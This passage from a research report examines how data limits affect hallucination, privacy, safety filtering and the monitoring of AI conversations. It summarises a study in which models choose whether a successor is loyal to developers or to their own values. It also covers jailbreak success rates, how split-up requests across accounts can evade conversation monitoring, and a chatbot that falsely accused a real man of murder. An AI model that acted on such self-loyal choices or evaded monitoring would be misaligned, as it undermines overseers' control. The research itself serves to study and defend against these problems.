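Cutting real text would have a much smaller effect, because facts in real collections appear anywhere from once to millions of times, while no fact in the example appears more than twice. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) calculated how the share of items that appear only once changes with the size of a dataset when a few items are very common and most are rare. In ordinary prose, this share falls so slowly as the dataset grows that halving the text would raise it by only about 7%, for example from 20% to 21.5%. In computer code, where rare items make up less of the total, halving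 would raise it by about a quarter. These figures come from word counts, and Cao and colleagues only assume that facts follow the same pattern. If they do, an 8% cut like the one from website opt-outs would raise the share in prose by less than 1%.

That reassurance applies to random cuts across a whole collection, but not to a town whose residents appear in two local newspapers, one of which opts out. The example represents that case fairly, since many people would go from two mentions to one.

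Removing a fact completely works better than partial removal, provided that the developer also teaches the model to abstain. If the developer deletes the 300 single records, the remaining 1,400 contain no single facts, but users may still ask about those 300 people. If the developer replaces each of the 300 answers with "I don't know", the single rate falls to zero, because the definition ignores such replies, and the model has seen how to respond. Partial removal is the worst of these choices for accuracy because it leaves enough text about a person for the model to produce an answer, but too little for the answer to be right.

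### Tests of the bound

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in very simple language models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The models were trained on 10,000 records about films. As the share of single facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with false statements rising more slowly than single facts.

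Miao and Kearns deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucinations by up to 40%, and a similar method helped in six of eight tests on fine-tuned language models. Repeating examples conflicts with the privacy advice to remove duplicates. A developer could avoid the conflict by repeating facts about films or chemistry and removing duplicates of facts about private people.

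Facts that appear only once in training data can also be useful. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to propose chemical formulas and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As that share rose, one of the models invented more false materials but also correctly predicted more real ones that were missing from its training data.

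Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that calibration depended on how often a model saw its data. After one pass, calibration error was about the same whatever the share of single examples, but after three or five passes it grew with that share. Developers who repeat permitted text because they have too little of it may face the same problem. But the experiment repeated only 4,000 fine-tuning examples, so it is a weak guide to pretraining.

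### Whether models with less knowledge are more overconfident

Base models seem to be well calibrated whether they know much or little. Researchers at Apple put each question to a model many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025). Base models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models know far fewer facts than large ones, so ignorance doesn't by itself produce overconfidence.

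This is compatible with the bound. A calibrated base model asked for an unfamiliar birthday might give a different date each time. Each date is probably wrong but stated confidently, so a user would have to ask repeatedly to see that the model is guessing.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration broke down after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and when models reasoned step by step before answering. They varied model size and training but not the amount of data, so their evidence about data limits is indirect. It still suggests that a developer worried about overconfidence should check its fine-tuning before blaming missing data.

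Cao and colleagues measured another kind of calibration, which is whether a model is as uncertain about text it writes as about text people write. As models write longer passages, their own small errors accumulate and they become too uncertain. Larger models were hardly better at this. At the rate Cao and colleagues estimate for prose, cutting the calibration error to a tenth would take about 10 billion times as much data, and losing half the data would increase it by only about 7%.

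The subject of the data appears to matter more than the amount. On questions about Korea in *KoSimpleQA* (2025), two Korean-focused models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters had calibration errors of 61.5 and 64.1 points, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, had 71.4. All three scores are very poor, and models often claimed nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers. Confident errors are also more common outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. This partly supports Google's worry about languages with less data, but Mandarin has a huge amount of text, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

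Rare facts also produce confident errors that are harder to repair. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which models gave at least 95% probability. For well-known subjects, the right answer was usually among the model's leading alternatives, and it fell outside the top 100 less than 8.3% of the time. For obscure subjects, it fell outside the top 100 over a third of the time in the worse of two models. A developer can't recover such an answer by choosing more carefully among the model's options, so the model has to abstain or get the fact from another source.

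### Private training and false statements

Differential privacy should make a model worse at rare facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that the model writes false statements, though in principle it could leave those facts out.

They needed facts that the model couldn't already have learned. They chose GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose public pretraining data contain nothing written after 2020, and collected Wikipedia articles created later, 124 about AI and 231 about science. They mixed these with 20,000 other articles and fine-tuned the model to write an article when given its title, with and without differential privacy. An automated tool then split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real one. The average shares of correct claims were:

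| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training therefore removed more than half of the gain from fine-tuning, and with the stronger guarantee the model did no better on AI than before it had seen the articles. The losses were small in absolute terms, and the loss for AI at ε = 16 was not statistically significant when scores were averaged by topic. Human raters checked a sample of 30 AI topics. For the better articles, they judged 51% of claims correct after ordinary training and 43% after private training at ε = 16. The share of claims supported by the source article fell further, from 54% to 32%.

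The losses were larger when all of pretraining was private. On the science articles, VaultGemma got 39.5% of its claims right, while the same-sized Gemma 3 got 50.4%. GPT-2, which OpenAI released before any of those articles existed, got 39.1%. VaultGemma, which had probably trained on the articles, was therefore hardly more accurate than a model that could not have seen them. VaultGemma did better on AI topics, with 43.2% compared with 27.7% for GPT-2 and 51.9% for Gemma 3.

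Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the noise in private training, which spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At ε = 13 or less, it learned nothing even with 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. This test probably exaggerates the problem, because it used only a few dozen facts and differential privacy works much better with large datasets.

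The privately trained models made more false claims than the ordinary one, but a developer could easily miss this because they were often better at predicting the text of the real articles, a common measure of quality. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably harm what GPT-J had learned in pretraining, so a hospital could start with a model trained on public text and fine-tune it privately on patient records without expecting it to lose its medical knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test whether training the models to abstain, or letting them look facts up, would reduce the errors.

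Older work on classifiers, which choose among fixed labels, found overconfidence rather than flatter predictions. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Private training lowered its accuracy from 91% to 85% and raised its calibration error from 2.8 to 14.9 points. They traced this mainly to the limit on how much each training example can change the model. A simple correction to the trained model's confidence, also fitted privately, reduced the error to about 3 points. This kind of overconfidence is therefore easy to fix, but rescaling confidence can't supply a fact the model never learned.

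### The duty to keep personal data accurate

Invented facts about living people are also a legal problem. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organization must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, any data that is inaccurate given what it is used for.

The best-known test case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The story included his correct hometown and number of sons, and the gap between the boys' ages was close. In a complaint to Norway's regulator, noyb (2025) argued on his behalf that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle. The group asked the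 regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him, to restrict the use of his data in the meantime, and to impose a fine.

OpenAI said ChatGPT's false claim that a man had killed his children came from an earlier version of the chatbot, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer repeats the claim. noyb responds that the false information remains in the system and that a small warning about possible mistakes is not enough (Dawn, 2025).

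The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noyb published only a screenshot. noyb says it could reproduce the answer from other accounts but has not shown this. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same conversation, so something he typed may have influenced the reply, but ChatGPT still invented the murders.

No regulator has ruled on the complaint, which noyb's case page still lists as pending twenty months after the filing. noyb had argued that Norway's regulator should decide it because OpenAI's Irish office had no real say over the model, but the Irish regulator had become the lead authority by June 2025.

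noyb had already complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, the textbook example of an arbitrary fact. OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

### More data, refusals or looking facts up

A model is more likely to get a fact right if it sees the fact often, so a developer could reasonably cite the accuracy principle to justify collecting more data about public figures, whose details the web already repeats many times. For a private person like Holmen, this would mean gathering many copies of his personal details so that a chatbot can repeat them to strangers, and few purposes would make that necessary. It would also compromise his privacy, because the repetition that helps a model learn his birthday also makes the birthday easy to extract. Differential privacy can't resolve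 this conflict, because it keeps a model from reliably learning a fact that only one record contains.

More text about a person can even cause errors. Heise online reports that ChatGPT falsely described a former court reporter as a criminal, attributing to him crimes from cases he had covered. His name had presumably appeared beside those crimes for years.

Refusals need no extra data, but developers have had little incentive to train for them. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, on average by answering,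 so it does better to abstain and score 0.

Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. A cautious model withholds some answers that would have been right, and blocking a name blocks questions about everyone who shares it. Suppressing a false answer may also not satisfy the GDPR if the model could still produce it. noyb says it doesn't, but the question is unsettled. Even so, if a chatbot's purpose doesn't require facts about private people, a model that reliably declines to give them would seem to serve both accuracy and minimization better than one trained on more of those facts.

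Looking up facts when a user asks makes sense for people whom users have a good reason to ask about. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports consulting a database of facts, even one built only from the training data, because the model no longer has to reconstruct a fact it saw once. A company can also correct or delete a database entry more easily than a fact in a trained model. But the database still holds personal data, which the company has to justify keeping. Kalai and colleagues add that the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing. A search for Holmen's name may now return articles about his complaint, which explain that the murders never happened. There will be no such articles about most people a chatbot slanders, so the model also has to be able to say that it found nothing.

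## How data limits affect learned behavior and safety monitoring

A chatbot that invents a murder instead of saying it found nothing has a behavior problem as well as a knowledge gap. Data limits can affect behavior both by changing the text a model learns from and by restricting which conversations its developer can keep to study what the model does in use.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

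The strongest evidence that leaving out data makes a model safer comes from research on biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model trained on almost no text about these threats still lacks the knowledge after someone tries to add it through further training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. To find the text to remove, they used another model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the relevant biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents, or 8–9% of the total. In a looser version, a small classifier screened the flagged documents in the last stage of training and cleared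 almost half of them. Other text replaced whatever the filters removed, so all the models trained on the same amount.

The test questions covered fairly harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous ones. Models can easily score well on such tests without knowing the facts. On the original version of this one, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that models could get right from the answers alone, and added a version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models scored about as low as guessing, while their general knowledge and common sense did not decline.

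O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the added safeguards but didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This supports the argument that nobody can extract information from a model that was never trained on it. Filtering also compares well with unlearning, which further training can reverse.

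The protection fails when someone supplies the missing text. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may find the information that was filtered out of its training data. Retraining combined with a supplied passage defeated every defense in the study. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is a modest amount of retraining, though collecting suitable text takes expertise. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create.

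### Filtering out toxic text

Filtering has worked less well against behavior such as insulting people or helping with crimes. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They gave every model the same safety training and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, a harmless step that often wears safety training away. Finally, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

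| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of moderately unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it, though the safest text may also have been less varied. The improvements came from what they added, including rewritten versions of unsafe web pages. One page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They also put a marker in unsafe text during pretraining and had the finished model avoid wording likely to lead to the marker, which lowered the attack success rate to 8.4%.

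Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below, from one of their two tests, run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic:

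| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushing the model away from it as it writes. If a model has seen little toxic text, that pattern tends to overlap with the patterns for unrelated ideas, so pushing against it does more damage. Li and colleagues found that toxicity was easier to detect in the internal activity of models trained on 4chan text. After steering, the models were least toxic when about 10% of their training text came from 4chan, and larger shares made them more toxic.

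The last row of the table overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering harmed its ability to predict ordinary text more than it harmed the clean model's. With medium steering, the 4chan model predicted ordinary text about as well as the clean model did with strong steering, and its toxicity score was 8.2 compared with the clean model's 19.8, so most of the advantage remains. But without steering, hostile prompts succeeded against both models at least 80% of the time, so the toxic training data did not protect the model by itself.

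Earlier work found a milder version of the same trade-off. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out the most toxic 9% of a dataset reduced toxic output by about 18% and the ability to recognize toxicity by about 1%. A developer that does nothing further to its model would probably accept that trade-off. But nearly all developers fine-tune their models, so the experiments by Li and colleagues are more relevant to them.

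O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with their own. A developer can remove a precise fact, such as a laboratory method, because it appears in only a few documents. Rudeness and willingness to help a criminal require no precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. On this account, filtering can keep a model from learning specific knowledge but not tendencies, which the model may need to have seen to avoid.

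### What models read about AI

Models are trained on a great deal of science fiction and safety research in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a model more likely to behave like those systems when told that it is an AI assistant.

They also used models with 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text, and one on text from which a word filter had removed about 9% of the documents, including most discussion of AI. Two others trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of generated documents, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. The models then answered thousands of questions with two options each. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The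 table shows how often the models chose the bad option, separately for questions whose scenarios the generated documents had covered and for questions kept out of them:

| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

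Filtering reduced a bad tendency here, contrary to what O'Brien and colleagues would predict, but adding good examples reduced it far more. The difference persisted after fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of AI misbehaving did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, which fits the finding that toxic text can make later correction easier.

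Tice and colleagues tested the models on choices between two written options, which is very different from testing how they act, and had the resources to train each model only once. Adding the good examples also lowered average scores on standard tests by 2–4 percentage points. But the generated documents made up only about 1% of the text, and adding them near the end of training worked almost as well as using them throughout.

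### Dangerous text and personal data

None of these filters looked for personal data. They selected text because it was dangerous, hateful or about AI, and such text only partly overlaps with personal data:

| | Identifies a living person | Identifies nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A post giving a woman's address and urging readers to attack her | Instructions for making a virus more contagious |
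| Harmless | A woman's account of her own infection | A geometry textbook |

A safety filter should remove harmful text, whereas data minimization is concerned with personal data. A virology paper contains personal data because it names its authors, but a developer could mask the names and leave the dangerous method in place. A story about a murderous computer may contain no personal data. The overlap between harmful text and personal data is probably small, so the success of a biology filter is not evidence that privacy limits make models safer in general, nor is the trouble with toxicity filters evidence that privacy limits make models more dangerous.

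Some of the findings apply to personal data by analogy. Removing a private person's phone number should work for the same reason as removing a laboratory method, since both appear in very few documents. A model can learn what harassment looks like from a toxic post whether or not the post names its real target. A developer could therefore probably mask the victim's name without making the post less useful for training, or use rewritten versions as Maini and colleagues did, although their study didn't compare masked with unmasked abuse.

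### What developers use conversations for

Minimization has a more direct effect on safety after a model's release, when its developer decides which conversations to keep. Developers use these conversations to train classifiers, which need real examples of harmful requests and of harmless ones that look similar. They also search them for patterns of abuse, and after an incident they review the records to see what happened and who else did the same thing.

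Data limits restrict each of these uses. Opt-outs leave fewer examples for training, and people who plan to abuse a model have the best reason to opt out. Immediate deletion makes it hard to connect one request with another. Suppose a criminal uses five accounts to build a piece of malware in forty harmless-looking parts over six weeks. If the company checks each request separately and then deletes it, all forty will look like ordinary programming questions. A company that keeps records for 30 days could connect most of the parts, but if it discovered the scheme on the last day, it would already have deleted the records from the first twelve days.

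The GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), allows an organization to keep such records in identifiable form for as long as their purpose requires, and detecting threats can be a legitimate interest. A company therefore has to show how long detection takes, but companies have published little evidence on this.

### Anthropic's change of consumer terms

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products to let it train its Claude models on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives safety as one reason, saying the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content "more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations". It says the data would also improve Claude's skills in areas such as coding. Anthropic would keep chats for five years if users agreed and, as before, for 30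 days if they declined. The change did not affect business customers.

Critics objected mainly to how Anthropic asked for consent. Wheeler (2025) pointed out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company had previously trained on chats only if users opted in, and now did so unless they opted out. Existing users saw a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch already set to "On", according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, and nobody could withdraw data already used in training. EMARKETER reported that some users found the five-year retention period heavy-handed.

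The safety reason is plausible but doesn't justify the whole change. A single setting covers both detecting abuse and improving Claude's coding, so a user can't help with one and decline the other. Anthropic also had another source of the most useful examples. According to a help page from October 2025, it could train its safeguards on conversations flagged for safety review whether or not the user had agreed to training. The new setting mostly added unflagged conversations. These can help a classifier learn what harmless requests look like and reveal abuse it missed, but Anthropic published no measurement of this benefit and didn't explain why safety work needs four-year-old chats.

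The terms have since become more detailed. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the chats the company keeps for training for up to five years as de-identified. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days and doesn't use it to train future models. For people who decline training but don't delete their chats, the document no longer states a 30-day limit, only that Anthropic keeps data as long as reasonably necessary. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists no change to the training choice or the five-year period among the revisions that took effect on July 8, 2026.

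### The dispute over business data

Business customers could previously get zero data retention, meaning the AI company didn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its strongest models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic would keep all inputs and outputs from those models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them.

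Anthropic made the argument from the malware example in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Criminals also steal legitimate businesses' login details, and the theft may show up only as a change from normal behavior, which nobody can detect without a record of earlier behavior.

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they couldn't let an outside company store their clients' information, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026). OpenAI took advantage on August 19 by presenting a system meant to make it unnecessary for the AI company to retain data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

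OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how this system, Private Safety Processing, works. The conversations stay on computers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with a key that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across them. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how severe it is, but its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires companies to report them.)

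About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and automated alerts go to their staff instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models added on November 9, 2026, still sets a 30-day retention minimum by default, though eligible customers can have zero retention for a limited time while the new system becomes available. The headline of Willing's article therefore goes too far in reporting that Anthropic dropped its requirement. OpenAI's promise has limits too, since OpenAI reserves the right to exclude models from zero retention.

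The new systems reduce the number of companies that hold a conversation, but somebody still has to keep it. They could still affect the necessity test, because an AI company will find it hard to argue that it needs its own copy if monitoring works just as well when customers hold the records. Neither company's announcement includes detection rates, so outsiders can't tell whether it does. A bank can investigate an alert about a stolen password better than Anthropic can, but there is reason to expect some detection to be lost, because a fraudulent company that receives an alert about itself will not report it. And if AI companies can't read new kinds of attack, they will have fewer examples for training the next classifier.

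### Clio and the limits of summaries

Anthropic has also tried to learn from conversations without having its staff read them. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that uses AI models to turn large numbers of chats into summaries of what people do with Claude. It works in stages, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of whether private information can still leak from such a tool, sets out:

1. A model extracts a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
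2. The tool groups similar descriptions.
3. It discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats, and groups that come from too few users.
4. A model writes a summary of each remaining group.
5. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1, for one that contains names or other direct identifiers, to 5, for one with only general details.

If 400 people ask for help with messages that impersonate a bank, Clio's summaries can reveal a new kind of fraud without identifying any of them. This is a compromise between privacy and safety, since an analyst studying trends doesn't need names. But the threshold that protects individuals also hides dangerous ones. If it were set at 50 chats, a criminal who made forty requests from five accounts would not appear in the results. Clio needs the original chats as input, so it limits what analysts see but not what the company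 collects. Staff can use it instead of reading chats to learn about common problems, but investigators still need the records after a rare and serious incident.

### Whether a model can learn discretion without private data

Even strict limits on training data don't keep a model from encountering private information after training. An assistant that answers someone's email reads about their illnesses, debts and quarrels, so it must be able to determine what to repeat and to whom.

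Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in the setting where they shared it. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A nurse can properly tell a doctor that the doctor's patient is pregnant, but telling the patient's employer would violate her privacy because the recipient and the terms are different. A list of forbidden topics can't capture this difference, because an assistant that never mentioned pregnancy would also keep the information from the doctor.

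Researchers have used the theory to test models. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in situations where people would not, and ChatGPT 57%. *PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) tested models as agents that carried out tasks such as writing messages. GPT-4 leaked sensitive details in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing a detail would be acceptable than when they had to act. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap resembles the difference between what models knew and how they tended to behave in the filtering experiments.

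Models don't seem to need real secrets to learn the norm. Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on only about 700 artificial examples, rewarding them for completing a task without disclosing details that didn't belong in it. The models disclosed much less and still did their tasks, and the improvement carried over to the agent tests in *PrivacyLens*. This makes sense because the lesson about the nurse depends on the roles of doctor and employer, not on who the patient is. The refusals Maini and colleagues generated also covered requests to violate someone's privacy.

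A model needs to learn why some facts are sensitive. Pregnancy, for instance, can be sensitive because some employers treat pregnant women badly. A model can learn this from news reports, court rulings and advice pages with the names masked. A crude filter that removes any text containing words about sensitive topics would also remove these sources, and could leave the model less able to recognize the information it should protect.

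## Synthetic data as a substitute for personal data

Lan and colleagues trained models to be discreet with private information using about 700 synthetic examples and no real personal data. If synthetic examples could teach a model everything else it needs, developers would have little reason to use personal data.

In draft guidelines on web scraping from July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) asks developers to consider synthetic data before they collect any personal data and, where feasible, to replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data afterwards. This follows from the necessity test, because real data aren't necessary if synthetic data work as well. The EDPB (2024) had already applied the same reasoning to bias, saying that a developer may use personal data to prevent it if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Article 4a of the AI Act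 sets a similar condition for sensitive data.

### Whose data stand behind synthetic data

A hospital that wants synthetic records for its sepsis model could have a language model rewrite each patient's record, changing the wording and perhaps some details. Each synthetic record would then be based on one real patient's record.

A hospital could fine-tune a model on all its patient records and have that model write synthetic ones. No synthetic patient would correspond to a real one, but the model may memorize some of the real records it was trained on.

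If the hospital fine-tunes the generator with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers any amount of output from the generator, because producing it doesn't use the records again. The output still depends on the patients' data as a group, but no single patient's record can change it much.

Finally, the hospital could create records of fictional sepsis patients without using its real patients' data. It could ask a general model that has never had access to its records to invent them, or use a program that simulates them from medical rules. The general model was still trained on other people's writing, so using it partly moves the privacy problem to the company that trained it.

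Synthetic data made without real records are only as reliable as the assumptions used to generate them. In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue that regulators should examine these assumptions at least as closely as the link to real data. A simulation based on the rules of a game or the law of gravity can be reliable with almost no collected data because those rules are well understood, but a simulation of sepsis would have to rely on less certain assumptions.

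The other three methods start from real records, so they don't free the hospital from privacy law. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft also published in July, anonymizing personal data is itself processing and needs a legal ground. A hospital that deletes the originals immediately afterwards can count this in its favor in the balancing test.

### How much synthetic records leak

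In October 2026, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared several of these methods in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. To avoid exposing real patients, they used a simulator to create 5,000 patient records and treated these as the private data. They added 100 more records, each with an invented identity and an invented medication, such as "Mabsartinib". A model could learn the medication's name only from that patient's record. Some of the added records appeared once in the training data and others up to 64 times.

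The researchers fine-tuned two models on different versions of the data. They then gave each model a record up to the planted medication and checked whether it ranked the right name above 6,300 other made-up names. The table shows how often it did:

| Training method | Qwen3.5 (4 billion parameters) | gpt-oss (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Names, addresses and other identifiers masked | 87% | 68% |
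| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| The same, with rare details replaced | 5% | 1% |
| Rare details replaced by a small Qwen model | 24% | 6% |
| Original records, differential privacy (ε = 8) | 0% | 0% |

Masking gave almost no protection, because the filter targeted identifiers, which don't include details such as an unusual medication. Rewriting worked much better, especially with instructions to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient. Models trained on these rewrites predicted unseen records nearly as well as models trained on the originals, while differential privacy removed much of that ability. Five of the six researchers work at OpenAI, which makes the rewriter that performed best, so an independent replication would be useful.

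The test is demanding because it assumes an attacker who already has nearly the whole record. But rewriting doesn't guarantee protection, and some details remain far more exposed than average. Of the 20 medications that appeared 16 times, the smaller model would still produce one particular medication about once in 200 attempts after the most careful rewriting, while the next most exposed would appear about once in 100 billion. Under the EDPB's draft, an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person, provided the attacker can be confident of the result.

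Zhao and colleagues attacked models trained on synthetic records. If the hospital published the synthetic records, attackers could work from those alone. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private generation, describes an attack by Meeus and colleagues that relies on short word sequences. If a generator has memorized a patient's record, the record's word pairs tend to appear slightly more often in the synthetic text. An attacker with a copy of the record can add up how likely its word pairs are in that text, and a high total suggests that the patient's record was in the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that attackers with only the synthetic text can achieve strong membership inference and even reconstruct significant parts of the training data.

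Companies often check synthetic data by looking for close copies of real records. In *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) warn that data can pass this check while membership inference still works, and that people with rare combinations of details face the most risk. Of the seven commercial tools they list as illustrations, two came with no privacy guarantee, and only one came with a guarantee that could be quantified.

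The EDPB's draft describes a better check for whether synthetic data reveal something about a particular patient. The data may reveal that a drug often causes a rash without being personal data, since that is knowledge about patients in general. The hospital can generate the data twice, with and without one patient's record. If an attacker can draw a conclusion only from the version that includes the record, the conclusion depends on that patient's data. This comparison closely resembles the definition of differential privacy, so private generation should be the easiest of the three record-based methods to defend.

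### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that when each new model is trained on data generated by the previous one, the models gradually become less accurate representations of the original data. They called this model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the models produce much the same output every time.

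The main cause is sampling. If 1% of people have some trait, the probability that a random sample of 100 people includes nobody with it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that perfectly copies a sample without the trait never generates it, so no later model in the chain can learn it without fresh data.

A trait that survives the first round faces the same risk in the next, so the chance that it has disappeared by the second round is about 53%. If the chain continues long enough, either nobody in the data will have the trait (a 99% chance) or everybody will (a 1% chance). Larger samples greatly slow this process. A sample of 1,000 people misses the trait only about once in 23,000 draws.

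Real models add two more kinds of error. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to the heights of adults and toddlers together, and training may not find the best version of the model. Each generation inherits the errors of the previous one and adds its own.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters over several generations, training each generation on text that the previous one had written to imitate Wikipedia articles. The models still learned part of the task, but they got worse at predicting real articles. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, the models got only slightly worse.

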